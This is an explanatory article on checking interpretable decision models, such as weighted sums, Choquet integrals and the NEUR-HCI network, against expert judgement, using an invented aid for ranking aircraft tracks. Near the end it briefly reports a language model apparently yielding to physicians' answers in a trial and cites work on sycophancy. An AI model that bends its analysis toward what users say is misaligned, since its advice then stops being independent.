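# Validating learned decision models against expert knowledge before use in defence and other safety-critical work

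## What a learned decision model is and what experts check

A learned decision model is a computer model that scores, ranks or sorts options using numbers fitted to data. Organisations use such models in lending, hiring, medicine and child protection, and researchers propose them for defence. In high-stakes work, people usually treat the model's output as advice and make the final decision themselves. Before anyone relies on that advice, domain experts (people with working knowledge of the decisions, such as physicians or air-defence operators) can inspect the model and compare what it has learned with what they know. Expert validation consists of this comparison and the corrections that result from it.

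In what researchers call decision aiding, a model recommends and a person decides. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, list three decision-aiding tasks: picking the best option, sorting options into ordered classes, and ranking them from best to worst. The model has to be readable for all three. Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, point out that domain experts need to understand the model to validate it, and that the decision maker needs to understand it on the spot, before making the final decision.

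### Criteria, scores and weights

A criterion is one attribute on which people judge options, scored here from 0 to 1. If one car is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and nobody needs a model to choose between them. Most real choices involve trade-offs. If the cheaper car has a smaller boot, for example, the choice depends on how much extra boot space makes up for a higher price.

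In the simplest model, the weighted sum, the weights settle it:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the option's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on. The weights are never negative, so raising an option's score on one criterion can never lower its overall score, a rule called monotonicity. The weights also add up to one, so an option that scores 0.7 on every criterion scores 0.7 overall.

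A model that scores cars on price, boot size and safety might use weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 (invented for this example). A cheap, cramped car with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 gets 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.62. A more expensive, roomier car with scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.65 and wins. If 0.1 of weight moves from boot size to price, the cheap car rises to 0.66 and the expensive one falls to 0.60, so the recommendation flips although neither car has changed. The weights are the model's parameters, and they alone set how much each criterion counts.

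It is hard for an expert to state the weights directly, because this means setting a fixed rate of exchange between unlike things that holds along the entire scale of both. Hüllermeier and Słowiński cite psychological work finding that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them. So developers often collect examples of decisions and let an algorithm search for the weights that reproduce them. The expert then reads the numbers instead of writing them, which is probably easier, because someone who could never have produced the figure 0.5 may still see at once that it is absurd.

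The weighted sum treats every criterion separately, so it cannot represent some preferences. Bresson and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a balanced option scoring 0.4 on both of two criteria to either option that scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other. To reproduce that preference, both weights would have to be below 0.4, but the weights must add up to one. Richer models can represent it, including the Choquet integral, a generalised weighted average that also gives weight to combinations of criteria.

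### An aid for ordering aircraft tracks

An invented example is an aid for an air-defence operator whose display shows more unidentified tracks than one person can examine at once. Each track is a moving mark that represents one aircraft, built from sensor data. The aid ranks the tracks in the order the operator should look at them. It scores them using three criteria: how near the aircraft is, how fast it is flying, and how far it has strayed from its filed route, the path in its flight plan. A higher score means the track is more urgent.

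Track 1 is an airliner flying fast on its route. Track 2 is a slow aircraft off its route, and Track 3 is near, fast and on its route. Track 2 scores higher than the others on deviation but lower on speed, so dominance cannot rank it against them. Whether a slow aircraft off its route should come before a fast one on its route depends on the weights. The aid does not identify anything as hostile, and the operator can ignore its ranking.

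Real systems of this kind predate the current interest in machine learning. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes studies of how US Navy air-defence personnel judge the threat from an aircraft. They drew on 18 cues but typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The cues included speed and range, but only one of the invented aid's three criteria, route-keeping, has a counterpart among the six most heavily weighted cues, which is proximity to an airlane. Those six also included the aircraft's origin and its response to electronic identification. The invented aid's three criteria are enough to explain the method, but a ship's air defence would need many more. Another scheme, in *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems (II)*, scores nine parameters from zero to two, doubles the score for the identification signal, and adjusts for pairs of parameters before adding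 the scores.

The Navy work also includes an early example of expert review. Experienced personnel found an existing algorithm for ranking tracks too simplistic, and the researchers went back to study how people actually made the assessment. Those studies led to a rule-based algorithm whose threat ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants, which means the two sets of ratings shared about half their variance. The algorithm was not a learned model in the sense used here, because its designers wrote the rules. The correlation measures agreement with the participants, not how often they were right about the aircraft.

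### Models of choices and models of outcomes

A model can agree with experts and still be wrong about the world, and developers can fit one to either experts' judgments or actual outcomes. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, called a model fitted to outcomes "actuarial" and one fitted to judges' own predictions "bootstrapping" (unrelated to the statistical method of the same name). For the aircraft aid, developers could model operators' choices from a log of which track experienced operators examined first, or model outcomes from a log of which tracks later turned out to need a response. Both models could have the same formula.

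An old example from maize growing shows how much a model of an expert's judgement can differ from a model of the outcome being judged. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that Henry Wallace proposed in 1923 using linear models to work out "what is on the corn judge's mind". *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (Love and Wentz, 1917) had already compared the visible traits of seed ears with the harvest they gave. It found that only the ear's circumference was significantly related to yield, and that traits such as length, weight and number of rows of kernels were of no value for picking high-yielding seed. A model of the judge should give weight to whatever traits the judge admires, but most of those traits should have almost no weight in a model of yield, even if the judge strongly objects.

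When an expert rejects a parameter in a model of choices, that is evidence against the model, which is meant to reproduce the expert's preferences, but it is not conclusive. People apply their own policies inconsistently, and a fitted model averages out the inconsistency. Dawes reviewed studies in which linear models of judges predicted the real outcome better than the judges did. In one, the models did better than every judge who was forecasting students' grades, and in another they did better than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. In a single disputed case, then, the model may be closer to the expert's usual policy than the expert's own judgment is. Hüllermeier and Słowiński also explain that the decision-aiding tradition does not assume that people's preferences already exist in their heads. People partly work them out along the way, so an expert who sees a surprising weight may reasonably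 revise their own view rather than the model.

When a model predicts outcomes, a disagreement between the model and an expert is about facts, and the expert can be wrong. Dawes reports that an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated at 0.19 with later faculty ratings, although that comparison covered only 23 students. Adding up test scores, grades and college selectivity with equal weights gave 0.48. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict survival, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which features to look for and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them. If so, a reviewer should take an expert's complaint that a weight has the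 wrong sign, or that a criterion is missing, more seriously than a complaint that a weight should be 0.3 instead of 0.2.

But the recorded outcome can also be wrong, or a poor measure of what matters. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where call workers judge whether a child is at risk and decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The models in use predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from the home, which is easier to record but covers only part of the risk. The researchers found cases that call workers consistently treated as high-risk and that the models missed. The disagreement exposed a fault in the choice of outcome, which more data of the same sort would not have fixed. Agreement among experts doesn't prove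 them right, however, since they can share a mistaken belief or a bias, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and accreditation, which the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines in its Instruction 5000.61, on modelling and simulation. Verification establishes that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

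For the aircraft aid, verification would catch a program that reads knots as kilometres per hour. Validation would check whether the aid ranks tracks in a good order for examination. A program that computes exactly the weighted sum its designers specified can pass verification but fail validation, if that sum is a poor guide to which tracks to examine first. Accreditation would be a named authority's decision that operators may use the aid for this task.

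Whether a model is valid depends heavily on its intended use. An aid may be good enough to direct an operator's attention, where a mistake means looking at the wrong track for a few seconds, but not nearly good enough to decide which aircraft to engage. DoD requires a statement of intended use that covers the class of problems, how the model will be applied and the kind of output it gives. The statement also has to make clear whether the model should match operators' judgement or predict what aircraft will do, so that reviewers know what to compare it with.

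### What a held-out test leaves unchecked

Developers usually test whether a learned model works by fitting it to part of the data and measuring its accuracy on the part they held out. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a small example, in which researchers fitted weights to one expert's choices between pairs of options for 12 fictitious characters. They left out each character in turn and predicted the expert's choices for that character, with a mean accuracy of 0.86. They then looked over the model's choices for newly invented characters to see whether those choices were sensible.

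The further step matters because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same errors. In the hotline case, a held-out test would measure how well a model predicts removal from the home, and a high score would be little evidence of how well it identifies at-risk children who stay with their families. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn of "deceptively optimistic evaluations" for this reason. Similarly, suppose the aircraft log treats the first track an operator clicked as the most urgent, even when the operator clicked it only to clear away something trivial. The model would learn from those clicks and then be tested against more of them.

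Some situations appear in neither the training data nor the test data, either by chance or because of how the records are made. A hospital has test results only for patients whom a physician chose to test, and an air-defence log may record what an aircraft turned out to be only if somebody examined it. If operators always ignore a certain kind of track, the log will contain no outcomes for it, however the data are split. People who know the work can supply the missing cases. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners in industry and found domain experts acting as "model breakers", who helped write test cases on which the model should behave in a known way, whether or not the data contained anything similar.

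A model can also reach right answers for wrong reasons. The best-known case is a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Models trained on records of expert work are prone to this because the records rarely contain the reasoning. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) notes that analysts often have only the final decisions, and that a model trained to copy those directly may not be consistent with what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose that nearly every aircraft off its route in the log was also slow, and that operators examined these aircraft first because they were off their route. A fitting procedure that allows negative weights could attribute their priority to low speed instead, by giving speed a negative weight. The resulting model would rank the held-out tracks correctly, since they show the same coincidence,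 but it would put a fast aircraft off its route near the bottom of the list. The accuracy figure would not reveal this error, but an operator who read the negative weight on speed would see it immediately.

### The order of work

Experts can interpret a model's weights only if those weights mean something, so the first step is to choose a readable model. Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) add in *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models* that an expert cannot easily check a model's parameters if several different sets of them can produce the same scores. Operators then record their own judgements about the criteria and about sample tracks before they see what the model has learned, because its numbers could influence theirs. Afterwards, they and the developers compare these judgements with what the model has learned.

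Developers need to diagnose each mismatch before changing the model. A faulty log, an overly simple formula, a slip by one operator and a real difference of opinion between two operators can all look the same in the comparison, but they call for different repairs. The developers make the corrections that the diagnosis supports, then test again on cases they didn't use to make those corrections. They need to retest the whole model because, in a weighted sum whose weights add up to one, raising the weight on deviation lowers the weight on nearness or speed and may disturb an order that was right before. The results then go to the authority that approves or refuses the aid for its stated use.

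## Choosing a model whose parameters experts can read

The developers' choice of model determines what an expert can check once the model is fitted. Most parameters in a neural network do not correspond to anything an air-defence operator would recognise. Weighted sums, additive models, rule lists, Bayesian networks and Choquet integrals have parts that an expert can read and dispute. But each of these models cannot represent some judgements that an expert might hold, however much data it is fitted to.

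### What the expert sees in each model

A weighted sum gives the expert one weight per criterion. An additive model still adds up one term per criterion, but it replaces each weight with a curve. An operator might see a plot in which urgency climbs steeply as an aircraft comes close and then levels off. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes additive models as sums of functions that each take one input, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats linear models and points-based scoring systems as special cases of them.

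Curves remove the fixed rate of exchange between criteria, but each criterion still adds to the score separately. Suppose two aircraft are equally near, one slow and well off its route (speed 0.2, deviation 0.8) and the other fast and almost on its route (speed 0.7, deviation 0.2). An operator may want to examine the off-route aircraft first when both are close, and the fast one first when both are far away. No additive model can give both orders, because the nearness curve adds the same amount to both scores whatever its shape. Developers can add terms for chosen pairs of criteria, but the expert then has to read a surface for each pair as well as the curves.

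A rule list is a series of if–then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. An operator could read "if nearness is above 0.7 and deviation is above 0.5, examine first" and object to it without any training in statistics. Rules can combine criteria, but all tracks decided by the same rule get the same priority, so a short list leaves many ties. Small differences can also change the priority abruptly, because a track with a nearness of 0.69 drops to the next rule, however far off its route it is. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that decision trees, which are closely related to rule lists, usually test one input at each branch. Such a tree can therefore only approximate a smooth trade-off between speed and deviation with a series of small steps.

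A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It suits models of outcomes, and for the aircraft aid it might estimate the chance that an aircraft has lost its radio, given its height, route and silence. The expert can check the arrows and then the tables, but a variable with five yes-or-no influences needs a table of 32 rows. The arrows cannot form a loop. The network gives only probabilities, so somebody still has to put a value on each outcome to rank tracks by urgency.

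| Model | What the expert reads | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One weight per criterion | Any combination effect, or a rate of exchange that varies |
| Additive model | One curve per criterion | A criterion whose importance depends on another criterion |
| Rule list | Ordered if–then statements | Smooth trade-offs, or differences between cases under one rule |
| Bayesian network | Arrows and probability tables | Feedback loops, or how much an outcome matters |
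| Two-way Choquet integral | Weights on criteria and on pairs | Effects that need three criteria at once, and some changes of priority |

### From balanced options to a Choquet integral

No weighted sum can represent the earlier preference for a balanced option, which scores 0.4 on both criteria, over options that score 1 on either criterion and 0 on the other. An additive model can if its curves flatten towards the top, but it still fails on the two aircraft above. The Choquet integral handles both cases. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010) build it up from the balanced option in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*.

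In a weighted sum, a criterion's weight is the score of an option that is perfect on that criterion and worthless on the rest. With two criteria, an option that is perfect on both has to score the sum of the two weights. Grabisch and Labreuche drop that requirement and give the pair its own weight, which is 1 because an option that is perfect on both should get the top score. Someone who dislikes lopsided options can set the weight of each single criterion at 0.3. An option that scores 0.4 on both criteria then gets 0.4 overall, which beats the 0.3 of an option that is perfect on one and worthless on the other.

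Most options fall between balanced and completely lopsided. An option that scores 0.2 on the first criterion and 0.8 on the second reaches 0.2 on both, and that shared part is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The remaining 0.6, on the second criterion alone, is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The total is 0.38, which is between the values of the balanced option and the lopsided ones.

For any number of criteria, the calculation works upwards in layers. It sorts the option's scores from lowest to highest, a₍₁₎ ≤ a₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ a₍ₙ₎, and multiplies each step up by the weight μ of the group of criteria that reach that level:

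score = Σᵢ (a₍ᵢ₎ − a₍ᵢ₋₁₎) × μ(criteria ranked i to n), with a₍₀₎ = 0

The empty group has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight.

In this form the expert would have to read a weight for every group of criteria. A simpler version allows interactions between two criteria but no more. The example above, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1, can be rearranged as

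score = 0.3a₁ + 0.3a₂ + 0.4 min(a₁, a₂)

The min term takes the lower of the two scores, so it rewards an option only for what it achieves on both. If each criterion alone had earned 0.7 instead of 0.3, the same rearrangement would give 0.3a₁ + 0.3a₂ + 0.4 max(a₁, a₂). The max term takes the higher score, so one good score is enough. With more than two criteria, the two-way Choquet integral is

score = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ [pᵢⱼ min(aᵢ, aⱼ) + qᵢⱼ max(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

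where w is the weight on a single criterion, p is the weight on a pair that has to be good together, and q is the weight on a pair in which either will do. The constraints are those of a weighted sum: all the weights must add up to one, and none may be negative. Having no negative weights still guarantees monotonicity, because raising one criterion's score never lowers a minimum or a maximum. In Grabisch and Labreuche's version each pair has a min term or a max term but never both, and an expert can read each weight as a percentage of the total score.

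### The aircraft aid's learned score

Suppose the developers of the aircraft aid fit a two-way Choquet integral to the log of operators' choices. With n for nearness, s for speed and d for deviation, they get

score = 0.20n + 0.35s + 0.05d + 0.30 min(n, d) + 0.10 max(s, d)

The five weights are all positive and add up to one. Speed alone contributes 35% of the score. Another 30% comes from the lower of nearness and deviation, so an aircraft scores on that part only if it is both near and off its route. A further 10% comes from the higher of speed and deviation.

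Both tracks have a nearness of 0.6. Track 1, the airliner, has a speed of 0.9 and no deviation, while Track 2, the slow aircraft off its route, has a speed of 0.2 and a deviation of 0.7.

| Term | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20n | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.35s | 0.315 | 0.070 |
| 0.05d | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 min(n, d) | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| 0.10 max(s, d) | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| Total | 0.525 | 0.475 |

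The airliner, Track 1, ranks first because it gains far more from its speed than the 0.180 Track 2 gains for being both near and off its route. An operator who thinks this order is wrong can see which terms produced it and how much each contributed. The importance index for each criterion and the interaction index for each pair of criteria summarise the weights, making them easier to compare with expert judgement.

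The formula also produces the reversal that additive models could not. When both aircraft have a nearness of 0.9, the slow off-route aircraft (speed 0.2, deviation 0.8) scores 0.610, higher than the fast one (speed 0.7, deviation 0.2), which scores 0.565. At a nearness of 0.1, the fast one scores higher, with 0.375 against 0.240.

### Preferences that a Choquet integral cannot represent

A min or max term compares scores on different criteria directly, so a given score has to mean the same thing on each criterion. If a nearness n of 0.6 means "worth a look" and a deviation d of 0.6 means "alarming", min(n, d) is meaningless. Each criterion therefore needs a curve, chosen or learned, that converts its raw measurement, such as a distance in kilometres, to a common scale of urgency.

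Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues, in *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, show that a model can fail to represent a person's preferences when developers fix those curves in advance. In their example, a dean compares students by their marks out of 20 in mathematics, statistics and language. For students who are good at mathematics, the dean gives language priority over statistics, and prefers marks of 14, 15 and 8 to marks of 14, 16 and 7. For students who are weak at mathematics, the dean gives statistics priority, and prefers 9, 16 and 7 to 9, 15 and 8. No Choquet integral on the raw marks can represent both preferences.

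This happens because all four students have their marks in the same order, with statistics highest and language lowest. A Choquet integral changes its weights only when that order changes, so it scores all four students with the same weighted sum, and the mathematics mark cancels out of each comparison. If the model also learns the curves, it can treat 14 in mathematics as equivalent to 16 in statistics. The two stronger students' marks are then in different orders, and the contradiction disappears. Even with learned curves, some preferences can't be represented. Bouyssou and colleagues construct a set of 11 comparisons on three criteria that no choice of curves and weights can reproduce. However, the preference in that set reverses ten times as one criterion improves, and few operators are likely to hold such a view.

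The formula is also harder to explain than a weighted sum. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) rates a Choquet-integral preference model "Medium" for interpretability and neural networks "Low". A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also gets "Medium", so the scale is too coarse to support a firm conclusion. Operators will probably understand the model better from the weights put into words, as above, than from the formula.

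### Grouping criteria into a hierarchy

The number of weights in a general Choquet integral grows quickly with the number of criteria. With n criteria there are 2ⁿ − 2 weights, one for each group of criteria except the empty group and the full set, whose weights are fixed. The car-buying example of Bresson and colleagues has six criteria and would need 62 weights. They organise the criteria into a tree instead. Buying price and maintenance cost combine into an overall price. The number of doors, the passenger capacity and the boot size combine into comfort, which then combines with the safety rating into technical quality. The final score combines overall price with technical quality. Three of these four steps have two inputs and need two weights each, and the comfort step has three inputs and needs six, so there are 12 weights to read instead of 62.

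That comparison is for general Choquet integrals. Restricting the model to interactions between pairs of criteria cuts the 62 weights to 20 that can vary freely, and the tree cuts those to 11. The tree removes more weights when there are more criteria. A pairwise model of the 18 cues that US Navy personnel drew on would have 170 free weights. Arranging the cues in six groups of three would reduce that to 50, which an expert could check a few at a time.

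In return, the tree restricts which criteria can interact. Boot size and purchase price are in different branches of the car tree, so the model cannot contain a term for a car with both a low price and a large boot, only one for a car with both low overall cost and high technical quality. More than one tree may also be sensible. Labreuche's *Towards the Use of Decision Models (Hierarchy of Choquet Integrals)* describes choosing a tracking system for air traffic by its position error, heading error and completeness, each measured for commercial and for recreational aircraft. An expert could group these six measures by type of aircraft or by type of error, and the two trees would allow different interactions. Choosing the tree is therefore a judgement that domain experts make before any weights are set.

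### NEUR-HCI, a network that learns the weights

Experts have traditionally built hierarchical Choquet models by hand, which takes a lot of their time. Bresson and Labreuche, who worked at the French defence and electronics company Thales, developed an alternative called NEUR-HCI with university researchers. It is a neural network whose parts correspond one to one with those of a hierarchical two-way Choquet model. A person supplies the tree, and the network learns the weights and curves from data.

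Each criterion has a small module that learns its curve as a weighted sum of S-shaped curves. The module keeps the slopes and weights from going negative, so the curve can never fall. Each step in the tree has a second kind of module, with one unit for each input and two for each pair of inputs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. One function turns each trained number into a positive weight, and another makes the weights add up to one. The constraints hold throughout training, so the developers don't have to check for them afterwards.

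The whole network trains at once by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's parameters to reduce its errors. It can learn from labels (good or bad), from numerical scores, or from pairs of options in which an expert preferred one. With pairs, training penalises the network whenever the preferred option fails to outscore the other by a set margin. That would suit the aircraft log, where an operator's choice of one track over another doesn't give either track a numerical urgency score.

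Bresson and colleagues tested NEUR-HCI on public datasets with 4 to 15 criteria and 119 to 1,728 examples. They split each dataset at random 1,000 times, fitting on 80% and testing on the rest. In two-class problems, the version with a tree and learned curves had a lower average error than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on all eight datasets for which they had a tree. An ordinary neural network did better than NEUR-HCI on six of the eight. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between splits. The gaps were large on the car data, where the error was 0.4% for the ordinary network, 1.9% for NEUR-HCI and 11.0% for logistic regression. When the task was to put pairs of cars in order, NEUR-HCI did best, getting about 0.9% of pairs wrong, against 1.7% for the ordinary network and 6.4% for a linear model.

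These results are good evidence that NEUR-HCI improves on linear models. They are weaker evidence that it matches the best opaque models, because the neural network it was compared with had only one hidden layer. The datasets for cars and for judgements of argument quality came with a tree. The researchers guessed a tree for each of the others, except one where they could not agree. Some of the guesses made the model less accurate than a flat one, and the researchers concluded that using no tree is better than using an irrelevant one. The network guarantees that a curve never goes against the direction set for it. In these tests, however, the researchers worked out from the data whether each criterion should raise or lower the score, without an expert's judgement.

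Most importantly for validation, no panel of experts examined the learned models. Repeated fits did end at nearly the same weights, and the paper suggested that experts could compare the weights with their expectations and add examples where the two differed. Accuracy tests cannot show whether experts can find faults this way. *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals* (Sebag, 2022) later added curves with a peak or a valley, for criteria where the best value is in the middle, and a module that selects the type of curve automatically. The expert still supplied the hierarchy. *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which applies Choquet layers to concepts in images, also describes the hierarchy in NEUR-HCI as fixed beforehand.

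### Whether only one set of parameters fits the score

A weight is hard to check if a different one could have given the same scores. Labreuche illustrates this with the function a × b × x. It equals 12x when a is 3 and b is 4, but also when a is 6 and b is 2, so arguing about the right value of a would be pointless. A model avoids this problem if it is identifiable, meaning that only one set of parameters produces a given scoring function.

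The two-way formula itself can fail this test. The minimum and the maximum of two numbers always add up to the numbers' sum, so the aircraft aid's score could equally be

score = 0.15n + 0.35s + 0.35 min(n, d) + 0.05 max(n, d) + 0.10 max(s, d)

Every track gets the same score as before, but deviation no longer has its own weight, and an operator might complain that the model ignores it. NEUR-HCI's formula allows both a min and a max term for the same pair. Developers should remove this overlap before showing the weights to an expert, so that each pair has only a min or a max. The group weights μ in the general formula do not have this ambiguity.

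In 2021, Bresson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two hierarchical Choquet models that give the same score to every possible option must have the same tree, group weights and curves. Every criterion has to affect the score, since the weights inside a branch that has no effect could be anything. Each curve must also be continuous and run from 0 to 1. If experts have already fixed the tree, as in NEUR-HCI, these requirements are enough to make the weights and curves unique.

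The theorem needs two further conditions to show that the tree is also unique. One is that, at every step in the tree, interactions must link all the inputs, either directly or through a chain. The score ½ min(a₁, a₂) + ½ min(a₃, a₄) breaks this condition because no interaction links the first two criteria to the last two. It could come from a single step with four inputs, or from two steps with two inputs each, followed by an average. An expert asked whether criteria 1 and 2 "belong together" would be judging a feature that the scores don't determine. A plain weighted sum has no interactions, so any grouping of its criteria is equally valid.

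The other condition excludes a step that only takes a minimum. Suppose a tree first calculates min(a₁, a₂) and then ½a₃ + ½ min(a₃, min(a₁, a₂)). Merging the two minimums gives ½a₃ + ½ min(a₁, a₂, a₃), which needs no intermediate step, so two different trees again give identical scores.

The same thing happens with maximums, since max(max(a₁, a₂), a₃) equals max(a₁, a₂, a₃). The published condition does not seem to exclude this case, because it requires at least two terms at each step when the formula is written using only minimums, and a maximum written that way, a₁ + a₂ − min(a₁, a₂), has three. Reviewers should therefore not draw strong conclusions from a branch that is a plain maximum either. The aircraft aid avoids all of these problems because its interactions link nearness to deviation and deviation to speed, and its only step is neither a plain minimum nor a plain maximum.

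The theorem compares models that agree on every possible option, but a log contains only some options, so several sets of parameters may fit it about equally well. Bresson and colleagues also left open whether two models with nearly the same scores must have nearly the same parameters.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many researchers believe that a readable model must give up some accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), for example, states that rule sets, decision trees and linear models often have modest accuracy on complex tasks, and that accuracy generally falls as explainability rises. The opposing view is that this trade-off is uncommon in practice, at least for data arranged in rows and columns, such as a log of aircraft tracks.

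Recent rankings favour opaque models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, found that neural networks and foundation models (large models trained in advance on many datasets) did as well as or better than boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and had long been the usual choice. The foundation models' lead has since become clearer, and they take the top eight places among 37 methods in the overall TabArena ranking that *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports. The benchmark's wider list of methods includes logistic regression and an additive model called EBM, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), but neither is near the top of that ranking. However, a method can rank high even if it wins on most datasets by margins too small to matter to an operator.

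*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable models with less readable ones on seven datasets, using a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, boosted trees scored 0.716 and logistic regression 0.701, a difference that many organisations would accept in exchange for a model they could check. On another, boosted trees scored 0.974 and logistic regression 0.358. Much of that gap comes from using a linear model, since a single decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on the same data. The paper's own design, a neural network built to be readable, scored 0.955. Its developers have an interest in that result, but the decision tree's score also shows that a readable model can come close to boosted trees on this dataset.

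Some evidence also counts against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks, in which opaque models had only a limited accuracy advantage, and a study of policy settings that found no direct trade-off. The policy study also found that supposedly readable models were not inherently easier to explain, so developers shouldn't assume that experts will understand a model just because it belongs to a readable class. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

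In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, one of the largest recent comparisons. They cite earlier work on additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own experiments compared readable methods only with one another, so they do not test the trade-off, but they do show that the choice among readable models matters. EBM and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) were consistently ahead for predicting numbers. No method led consistently for sorting cases into two classes, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little help in choosing one.

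The evidence suggests that the best opaque models are now usually more accurate than readable ones on spreadsheet-like data, but the gap varies too much to predict in advance. It may be smaller when data are scarce, as they often are in defence. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. Developers of the aircraft aid can measure the gap for their own log by fitting a strong opaque model alongside the Choquet integral and testing both on the same held-out tracks. If the opaque model is much better, it may have captured a curve or an interaction that the readable model lacks, and the developers can try adding it. They should also check that the extra accuracy does not come only from better predicting the clicks that cleared away trivial tracks.

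## Recording expert judgement before the model is shown

Operators should write down their own judgements before they see the weights in the aircraft aid's score. If the developers first showed them the weight of 0.35 on speed and asked whether it looked right, many would probably say yes, but their agreement would be poor evidence. People tend to rely too much on the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring, so the developers could not tell how much of the answer came from the operator and how much from the number on the screen.

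### How a visible answer changes expert judgement

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of seeing an AI tool's output before making a provisional diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists used the tool to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven of them saw its output together with the X-ray, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the tool flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The first group also followed the tool's mistakes more often. On findings where radiologists usually agree, the first group's accuracy was 62% when the tool was wrong, compared with 66% for the second group. Both the groups and the differences between them were small.

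Radiologists who saw the tool's output immediately also agreed more with one another. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.49 for those who recorded a diagnosis first. Someone validating the tool could mistake the extra agreement for a shared professional opinion, when it probably came from the tool. The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first later changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the tool. That reluctance could harm a patient if the tool was right, but it keeps the experts' recorded judgements independent of the model.

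Seeing a model's answer can strongly influence even numerical estimates. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimates influenced the final answers nearly as much as the experts' own first estimates did. Moving towards good independent advice is often sensible in diagnosis, but it undermines validation. If an operator would have given speed a weight of 0.1, sees the model's 0.35 and settles halfway between them, half the disagreement disappears without any new evidence about aircraft.

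Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the drop may be smaller with a real tool.

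Seeing the model first does not always make decisions worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians a customised version of the language model GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw it first did significantly better. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so physicians lost little by following it. When experts validate a model, nobody yet knows whether its advice is good enough to follow.

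In the same trial, transcripts suggested that the physician's answers had also influenced the AI, although it was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering them. Operators' answers cannot influence a model with fixed weights in this way, but they can influence its developers. If several sets of weights fit the log equally well, developers who have seen the answers may pick the set that matches them. Developers should therefore freeze the fitted model before the operators answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) also suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

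### How many experts, and from which roles

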